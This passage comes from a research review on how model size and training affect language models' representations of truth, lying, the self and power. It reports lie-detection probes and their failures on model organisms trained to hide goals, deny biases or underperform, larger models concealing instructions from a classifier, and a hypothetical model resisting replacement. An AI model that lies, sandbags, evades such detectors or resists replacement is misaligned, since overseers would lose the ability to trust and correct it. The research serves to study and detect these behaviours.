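Probes generally transferred better between datasets in the larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. This was true of all three training methods: difference of means, logistic regression and a method that needs no labels. In the 7-billion model, difference of means did worse than the other two, so part of that model's disadvantage came from the choice of probe. However, a difference-of-means probe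 trained on cities and their negations did poorly even in the 70-billion model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

Steering false statements towards true did not work consistently better in the larger model either. An effect of 1 means a complete switch. With logistic regression, the effect was larger in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion-parameter one for all four true-false training sets, rising from 0.13 to 0.55 for city sentences. With difference of means, the effect was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model for three of the four sets, falling from 0.77 to 0.58 for city sentences.

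The representation of truth seems to become more abstract between 7 and 70 billion parameters, at least in this family of models. Simple, uncontroversial statements cannot show whether the direction represents truth or something close to it, such as what people commonly believe. The experiments also did not test whether the models represent their own lies.

### Lying on instruction

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied lying in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive.

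The researchers started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it believed the answers. The model then answered each question under one prompt that encouraged honesty and another that encouraged lying. There were 64 prompts of each type, and the lying ones included pressure, role-play and direct instructions. Some of the resulting falsehoods may not be lies, because a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the false belief.

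The team compared four detectors:

| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Another AI model reads the answer and any reasoning written before it |
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer |
| "Did you lie?" probe | The activation where the model answers yes or no to this question |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie |

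They trained the last three detectors separately for each model, so none had to transfer between models. The training examples for the "Did you lie?" probe included honest answers, lies that the model then admitted, and lies that it denied. Honest answers and denied lies both end in "no", so the probe has to use more than that word to tell them apart.

They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. For all four detectors, balanced accuracy rose with the model's score on an index of general capability. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that balanced accuracy and capability rank the models identically.

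These are correlations with capability, which depends on training as well as size. Results for individual models help to separate the two:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Capability index | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
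| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1,000 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both probes did much better on Qwen3.5-4B than on the older 4-billion-parameter model, which is almost the same size. They also did better on it than on the older Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Size cannot explain these differences, so they must come from the newer generation's training or design. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score in the study, but the "Did you lie?" probe did worse on it than on Qwen3.5-4B.

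Size may still matter within a generation. The "Did you lie?" probe improved from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion or 27-billion one, but not beyond. The largest Qwen model in the table also uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, so it is unclear which number to use as its size.

The reasoning judge's results partly depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which does not normally write out reasoning before answering, and 0.94 on the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B, which can. Without written reasoning, the judge has little basis for telling a lie from a mistake. Newer models tend to be more capable and to write out their reasoning, so the judge's accuracy would rise with capability even if the models' representations of lying were equally clear.

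Cooney and colleagues see the trends as some evidence that representations of honesty become more accessible as capability rises. The results show no size below which lying cannot be decoded. Even on Gemma 4 E2B, at the bottom of the size range, the other three detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.81.

### Models trained to lie

A model that has acquired a hidden goal in training may lie without being told to. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. It can be hard to tell whether a model organism is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might know that this is false, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven existing families of open model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

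They therefore trained 13 of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One type assumed that every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The belief appeared in its written reasoning and affected other tasks. For example, it used the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French. On new tasks where gender was relevant, models of this type used the gender they were trained to assume 60% of the time for one Qwen version and 78% for the other.

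The choice of starting model mattered because Llama-3.3-70B, which researchers had often used, produces false confessions. Before any special training, it produced confessions to each of four hidden behaviours on seven or eight of 40 questions. The two Qwen models, less than half its size, did so on at most one.

All three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on the model organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives median scores.

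| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold for calling an answer a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest answers score 1 to 3, lies score 4 to 6, and the threshold is 7. The detector labels every answer honest, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, even though its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of a standard set of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores contained some information about lying, although its classifications were close to chance.

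The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier again scored close to chance when the team used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model behave like the gender model organisms, so training the lie into the model was not the only cause of their low scores. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so only its drop on the trained models can be attributed to training. The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favoured it because the team had kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the model's belief.

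Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success with the same seven types of model organism, using versions based on Qwen3.6-27B. Their probe, a small neural network, read six layers and every token of the latest question and answer. They trained it on 163,016 conversations, mostly written by other models, in which the falsehoods contradicted well-known facts or something in the conversation. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe.

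They also tried linear probes that read one layer at one token. These had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading more of the model's activations therefore accounts for between half and all of the improvement. Any remainder comes from differences in training data, questions and honest examples, whose effects they did not separate.

In this comparison, the successful probe also had access to the model's written reasoning, where the hidden behaviour was visible. In another test, the team removed the reasoning and asked the model whether it had responded truthfully. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 across the seven types. Comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie worked about as well overall, so the information was also present in the model's output probabilities.

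The type with the lowest score had learned to do badly on mathematics questions in English. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, without such an example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. A low score can therefore mean that the model is not lying in that context, rather than that it is lying undetected.

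An eighth model organism provided a more direct test. It was trained to favour a fictional company when talking to one group of users, and to deny doing so. With that group, the probe separated false denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. With other users, the model did not have the goal, so the same denial was true, and the AUROC fell to 0.745. The probe was evidently responding to more than the wording of the denial, but the second AUROC should ideally have been 0.5, because all the answers were honest.

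These experiments all used models with 27 billion parameters, but the detectors' results ranged from close to chance to nearly perfect. Researchers who had used only the detectors that failed might have concluded that a model of this size does not represent the lies it was trained to tell.

### Is there a minimum size?

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested nine models from three families, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. When they used their probes to monitor models working as agents, every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family with more than one size.

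A similar gap appeared when they asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion parameters or more. They did not test any models between these sizes, so the improvement could have been sudden or gradual.

A second AI model had judged which of these answers were false. Some of the smallest model's false answers may have been mistakes due to missing knowledge, and a lie detector should not flag those. To check belief more carefully, the team ran another experiment using only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards a different answer. Detection was again weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, so missing knowledge probably does not fully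 explain the result.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found no such gap in Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained several facts, such as a record of a fault in an app, followed by a question and an answer that either reported or contradicted them. They tested whether a linear probe could tell the two kinds of answer apart.

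| Parameters | AUROC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order | Separation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.981 | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 0.989 | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| 8 billion | 0.993 | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| 70 billion | 0.995 | 0.5% | 3.6 |

The last column helps because AUROC cannot rise above 1 and so hides differences between good detectors. If the scores of truthful and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, then

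AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By this measure, the 70-billion model separates the answers somewhat better than the 1-billion model, and the improvement is gradual. The same conversion puts the probes on political answers at 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations for the 2-billion model and at least 2.9 for the models with 9 billion or more.

The two experiments tested the probes differently. Cundy and Gleave defined a deceptive answer as one that the conversation directly contradicts. Other AI systems had written all the answers, so the Llama models processed falsehoods that they had not produced. Training and test examples came from the same dataset, and the probe relied partly on how the answers were phrased. The high score at 1 billion parameters shows that a probe can decode this kind of falsehood from a small model, but it does not establish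 that the model has a single direction for lying that works across contexts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on conversations by other models, then tested them in new contexts. The probes had to recognise a model's own falsehoods on subjects where the conversation did not contain the truth. Small models did badly on this harder test, much as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model did with truth. Both results are evidence that small and large models differ in how abstract their representations are. But the apparent minimum size depends partly on the method, since rewording the follow-up question affected the results much more for the smallest models than for the larger ones.

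### When larger models give less away

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) prompted models to hide what they knew about a subject, such as athletes or philosophy, and then had them write short stories about other things. They used a classifier to identify, from the stories alone, which models were hiding something. The classifier was less accurate for larger Qwen3 models, and for the largest models in the study it was no better than chance.

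The classifier had no access to activations, and the stories did not contain lies about the hidden subject. A model hiding what it knows about athletes has no reason to lie in a story about a lighthouse. The classifier could therefore succeed only if the instruction to hide something also affected unrelated writing. Larger models may be better at applying the instruction only where it is relevant. Their activations could still represent the instruction clearly while they write the story, since a model can represent something without using it. Ashok and colleagues did not look for this representation in the activations.

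Both trends can therefore hold in the same family of models. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.68 on Qwen3-4B and 0.76 on Qwen3-32B. The probe used the models' activations from just after they had lied, while the classifier used stories in which the models had no reason to lie.

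## The self

A liar says something they believe is false, so representing lying may involve representing the liar. Researchers have looked for four kinds of self-representation in language models, and a model could have one without the others.

| What the model might represent | Evidence that would count | Other ways to get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, a character in a dialogue | A direction that separates the assistant from other speakers and affects who the model claims to be | The direction represents politeness or the layout of a chat |
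| Facts about itself | Correct answers that depend on what this model is and can do | The model memorised descriptions of itself |
| Its own text | It treats its own text differently from similar text by other models | Differences in length, style or quality |
| Its own internal states | Its reports change when researchers change the state | The change makes it say "yes" to everything |

### The assistant as a character

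Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that activated strongly on prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. In ordinary text, it responded to dialogue and to various assistants. When they fixed the feature at minus two times its maximum value and asked the model who it was, it answered "I am a person who is here to help you" instead of saying it was an AI made by Anthropic.

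This is a single example with an extreme setting. Feature values in this autoencoder never fall below zero, so setting a feature to a large negative value does more than remove it. The answer still shows that the model's description of itself depends on something along this direction.

The team also asked the model four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and discarded features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, service workers, fictional characters who realise they are fictional, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Another responded to people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Templeton and colleagues warn that an active feature for consciousness does not mean the model is conscious, since the model could use the same feature to deny having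 feelings. Neither experiment included a smaller model.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the character in three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They then calculated a direction:

a = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles)

The roles varied most along a direction close to this one. In all three models, they fell in a similar order along that main direction, with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, consultants and the default assistant at the other.

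Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as AI. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo.

Steering base models with the same direction made their completions of "My job is to" describe therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often. This suggests that the assistant starts as a helpful human character learned from ordinary text, and that post-training adds the idea of being an AI.

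The three models have 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters and come from different developers, so Lu and colleagues did not vary size while holding training fixed. Their results also don't cover models with fewer than 27 billion parameters.

### Facts a model can state about itself

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes some of the dataset's tasks, in which models recognise their own text, report facts about themselves such as their training data, and follow instructions that require self-knowledge.

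*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of 18 models, reused three kinds of task from the dataset. In one, a model has to decide whether it could more feasibly persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. On average, the models scored 62% above the random baseline on questions of this kind and 161% above it on questions about other people's mental states.

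Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, while smaller or older models such as Qwen3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku generally did worse. These scores cannot show how self-knowledge depends on size, because they combine 15 abilities, most of which have little to do with self-knowledge, and because the models differ in training as well as size. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that scores on the original dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, so they may partly measure general capability.

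Correct answers are also weak evidence that a model represents itself. A developer can train a model to describe itself as a neural network, just as they can train it to describe itself as a pirate. The persuasion question is harder to answer from memory, because the model has to infer that a text program can't use its looks to persuade. But it could make the same inference about any chatbot. A better test would be to ask the same questions about another AI system with different abilities, and check whether the model's answers and activations distinguish that system from itself.

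### Recognising its own text

In early tests, researchers asked models directly which text was theirs. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that ten leading models could not consistently recognize their own text and tended to choose whichever answer seemed best. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that this 8-billion-parameter model could tell its own text from human text on four datasets. It could also tell its text from other models' text on three of those datasets, but this ability mostly disappeared when the texts were similar in length.

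High accuracy on tests of whether models recognize their own writing can be misleading. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written each of 1,000 texts. Each model had written 100 of them, so a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time.

A model may also treat its own text differently without being able to say that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain about the next token:

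H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible next tokens

The entropy, H, is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. G. and Lindsey had each of five chat models read its own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

In chat models of about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, the difference between a model's own text and other text grew with size, from close to zero at 2 billion to between 0.1 and 0.4 at 70 billion. However, each size group contained two or three models from different developers, and only the Qwen2.5 family appeared in all four, so the trend could reflect differences in training as well as size.

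Post-training clearly matters. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its stages of training, with the number of parameters fixed at 32 billion. The base model showed almost no difference between its own text and other text. After training on example conversations, the model showed a difference, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn. After preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the difference appeared in other formats too.

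This kind of recognition may not require a concept of the self. G. and Lindsey found that the models represent how surprising each new token is, given their own earlier predictions, and that changing this representation changes the entropy. Few tokens in a model's own text are surprising by this measure, so its entropy could fall when it reads that text even if it doesn't represent who wrote it. The models could also report whether someone else had written the start of their answer, but through a different mechanism.

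### Reporting internal states

A model that says it is thinking about the sea may only be producing a plausible sentence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The model must not work out the state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, which requires more than the state influencing its next word. Lindsey does not directly demonstrate that models meet this last condition.

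To test for introspection, Lindsey calculated directions for 50 words, added them one at a time to Claude models' activations, and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions.

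In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the direction for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's judgement of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

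Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but performance among the other Claude models did not correlate strongly with capability. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes. The study also compared versions of the same pretrained model with different post-training, and this difference alone changed the results considerably.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested smaller open models. They found that Lindsey's question does not work on Llama-3.1-8B, because injections increased "yes" answers to it just as much as they did when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one, a task where a general tendency to say "yes" cannot help.

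| Model | Five sentences, best setting | Ten sentences, average over settings | The same average after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | At most 20% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | About 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | About 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The first column suggests that the ability appears between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The second column shows that even the larger models fail at most layers and strengths. The last column shows that the smallest model could learn the task and, on average, ended up better at it than the larger models. A billion parameters are therefore enough for this ability, though ordinary training did not produce it in the smallest model.

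Hahami and colleagues compared models within a family, but they did not hold training fixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama belongs to an earlier release than the other two. All three Gemma 4 models beat chance, including the smallest, which has about 2 billion parameters. However, the largest has a different design and uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

A model could also do the task without introspection in Lindsey's sense. It could find the disturbed sentence by noticing that one set of activations is unusual, without representing those activations as its own thoughts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports this simpler explanation. In tests with 821 concepts, a Qwen and a Llama model often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

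Post-training can both create and hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo-3.1 32B, training on example conversations did not help, but after preference training the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. This advantage almost vanished when researchers shuffled the preferences. By contrast, G. and Lindsey found that the closely related OLMo-3 began to recognize its own text during training on example conversations, so the two abilities seem to develop separately.

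The researchers then removed the direction that makes the Gemma chat model refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which usually denied injections even though its activations showed clear signs of detecting them. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. A model may therefore detect an injection even when it denies noticing one.

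### Its own beliefs and other people's

A model that represents itself as one thinker among others should be able to distinguish its own beliefs from theirs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". If Noor missed the swap, the statement is true in the story but false according to Noor.

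Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two chat models with 7 billion parameters each. In Mistral-7B, the probes could predict whether the statement was true in the story from many parts of the attention layers. From a smaller group of parts, they could predict whether Noor would believe it, with over 80% accuracy. Without steering, the model answered both versions correctly for 31% of stories. Steering it along a direction that combined the two perspectives raised this to 58%, while steering along a random direction raised it only to 32%.

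The study treats what is true in the story as the model's own belief, so the probe's results cannot show which of the two it detects. To distinguish them, researchers would need stories that the model misunderstands. On those stories, a probe for the model's belief should match the model's mistaken reading.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, ran similar probes on Pythia models, which vary in size but were trained on the same text. Even in the 70-million-parameter model, a probe could identify what was true in the story with 95% accuracy. Accuracy for the character's beliefs rose gradually with the logarithm of model size but reached only about 60% at 12 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing.

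Training mattered at least as much as size. Llama-2-13B, which was trained on nearly seven times as much text as Pythia, reached about 80% accuracy. Fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as an assistant improved its accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, to the level of the 12-billion-parameter base model. In a later version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added control tasks and concluded that the representations are real but sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

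Models seem to need both size and data to use these representations. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) had models predict where a character would look for an object that someone had moved. Every Pythia model performed at chance. The OLMo 2 models were trained on at least ten times as much text, but only those with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Even these two handled false beliefs only when the final sentence was about where the character "thinks" the object is, and they did worse than chance when it was about where the character looks.

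### A small model that speaks as an assistant

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 2 billion parameters on conversations in which an AI assistant says "I". The model then gives its name, says that it has no body and declines to claim feelings. It might represent itself or a character who says these things.

Fairly small models can probably learn a coherent character. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers trained them only on short reactions written from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. The models' answers to other parts of a psychological questionnaire then shifted towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, more than general negativity or similar wording could explain. The paper calls this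 a belief about the self, but a model that had learned to play a person with low confidence would give the same answers.

Researchers can distinguish a character from the model itself by changing one while keeping the other fixed. G. and Lindsey did this with models of 27 billion parameters or more by telling them all to speak as pirates. Each model still had lower entropy on its own pirate text than on other models' pirate text, so the effect did not depend on the assistant character. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest entropy when it both wrote and read as the default assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similarly mixed results for Gemma 3 27B. The model could still detect injected concepts when answering as the user, though less often. In a story about named characters, it began to report injections that had not happened.

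The evidence suggests that the self in small models is a character. Chat models with about 2 billion parameters did not treat their own text differently from other models' text. The smallest Gemma 4 model could locate a disturbed sentence, but this does not show that it connects the disturbance with the assistant it speaks as. Nobody has repeated the pirate test on a model this small, or checked whether the 1-billion-parameter Llama can still find injections when it speaks as someone else after training.

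A representation of the character may still be enough for a model to pursue some goals. For example, a model could try to stop a developer from replacing "the assistant" even if it cannot recognise its own text or detect anything about its internal states.

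## Power, influence and value

"A model represents power" can mean three things. The model may recognise that a text is about power, such as a history of a coup. It may keep track of who has power over whom, for example that a landlord can evict a tenant but not the reverse. Or it may prefer outcomes in which it has more power.

Researchers have plenty of evidence that models recognise power as a topic, because they can test this by comparing texts with and without it. The manipulation and biding-time features in Claude 3 Sonnet are evidence of this kind. To show that a model tracks which agent has power over another, researchers need stories that use the same words with the roles reversed. Showing that a model prefers power is harder still, because its choices must depend on power itself and not on the money or comfort that often comes with it, and the preference must also affect what the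 model does outside the test. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

### Directions for power and honesty

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made an early attempt to find a direction for power. They used a dataset of scenarios ranked by how much power they involve, covering ten types such as military, economic and expert power. The method has three steps:

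1. Give the model a scenario, ask it to consider the amount of the concept in it, and record the activation at the last token.
2. Pair up scenarios and subtract one activation from the other.
3. Take the direction along which these differences vary most.

The power direction was 72.5% accurate, the lowest accuracy among five concepts. The others were the pleasantness of a situation (81.0%), morality (85.0%), risk (90.7%) and probability (92.6%). The study gives one figure per concept, so it does not show how accuracy changes with model size.

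Zou and colleagues studied the model's own behaviour by comparing its activations under contrasting instructions, such as to seek power or to avoid it. They then trained small weight adjustments that pushed the activations in either direction, and had the models play 30 text-based games that score how much power a player acquires.

| Model | Pushed towards power | Unchanged | Pushed away from power |
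|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 7 billion | 108.0 | 106.2 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 13 billion | 105.5 | 105.4 | 99.9 |

Pushing the models away from power lowered the score by about six points at both model sizes, while pushing them towards it made little difference. But the adjustments also targeted immoral behaviour, so the models may have gained less power only because they behaved better.

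The honesty direction initially seemed to do better, with over 90% accuracy at telling whether Zou and colleagues had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest. However, a detector based on it also responded when a model merely discussed lying, for example when it admitted to a bad grade but said it would be tempting to claim a better one. Similarly, their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They concluded that it may not reliably track intent, if the model has any. A detector for power could likewise respond when a model merely discusses power.

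For truth, there is a comparison across model sizes, using questions that invite common misconceptions. Depending on which of three sets of training examples was used, a truth direction picked the right answer 55–59% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, 50–54% in the 13-billion one and 66–70% in the 70-billion one. The largest model did best, but the 13-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one.

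The closest work on influence between agents is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which uses linear probes to detect persuasion in conversations. The probes were applied to a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, so some information about influence can be decoded at that size, but they were not compared across model sizes.

None of these experiments measured concepts of power or influence in models that differed only in size. The evidence that these concepts appear only in larger models is therefore weaker than the evidence for similar claims about lying and recognising tests.

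### Measuring preferences with paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. Because models do not always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

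P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has 0.2 and 0.8. The chance is then Φ(0.8), or about 79%.

The model's preferences are coherent if the fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting. They are incoherent if they form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. The three pairwise choices among three outcomes can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

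More capable models also had more definite preferences, and fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

In most of these comparisons, "scale" means a model's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Coherence rises with general capability, but the models came from several developers and were trained differently, so the trends do not isolate the effect of size. Part of the reason for the trends may be that a weak model that misunderstands a policy proposal will choose inconsistently even if it has stable preferences about policy.

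### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read only that outcome. The probes became more accurate as model size increased, and in larger models they predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

Lower probe accuracy on small models is hard to interpret, because their inconsistent choices leave less for any probe to predict. The gap between the probes and the directly fitted utilities is more informative, and it narrowed as models became more capable. This suggests that more consistent choices are not the only reason probes do better on more capable models, and that utilities are also easier to read from those models' activations.

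The probes might still be detecting something other than a preference. Zou and colleagues found that when a chat model read about pleasant and unpleasant situations, one direction accounted for much more of the variation in its activations than any other. If that direction represents how good a situation is for people, a probe could use it to predict many of the model's choices. Steering along that direction would test whether the model uses it when choosing.

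### Preferences about power

Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome separately for how much coercive and non-coercive power it would give an AI, then calculated how strongly these scores correlated with each model's utilities. The correlation with non-coercive power was moderately high and did not change with MMLU score. The correlation with coercive power was generally more negative in more capable models, although some capable models were exceptions.

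This does not support the idea that a preference for power appears only in larger models. It also does not show that any of the models prefers power itself. The example below uses outcomes from the study, but the scores are invented to represent a model whose preferences depend only on how pleasant an outcome is.

| Outcome | Utility | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving $10 | 1 | 0 |
| Receiving $500,000 | 4 | 3 |
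| Becoming a fry cook at McDonald's | 0 | 0 |
| Becoming chief technology officer of Google | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.89, even though the utilities don't depend on power. Similarly, a model could reject coercive power because it learned to reject violence in post-training. A better test would use pairs of equally pleasant, equally harmless outcomes that differ only in the power they give.

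Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The team notes that this does not mean the models actively resist changes to their values.

### Do forced choices create preferences?

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that this kind of ranking depends on how the question is asked. GPT-4o valued lives from some countries above others on a scale with no neutral point, but valued them all equally when the scale had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and offered "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model.

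Mazeika and colleagues had already partly answered this objection in the original paper. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, so forced choices can still show indifference. Utilities fitted the choices much better after averaging. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each gave similar rankings when the researchers changed the language, wording or labels of the questions.

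However, a model that failed to compare the outcomes could also answer "A" every time. And if a model slightly favours one country, enough repetitions will turn that slight preference into a ranking. The neutral answers are ambiguous too, because developers may have trained models to answer that all lives are equal. A ranking would be more convincing if it also predicted what a model does when nobody asks for its preferences.

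### Coherence without size, and preferences without effects

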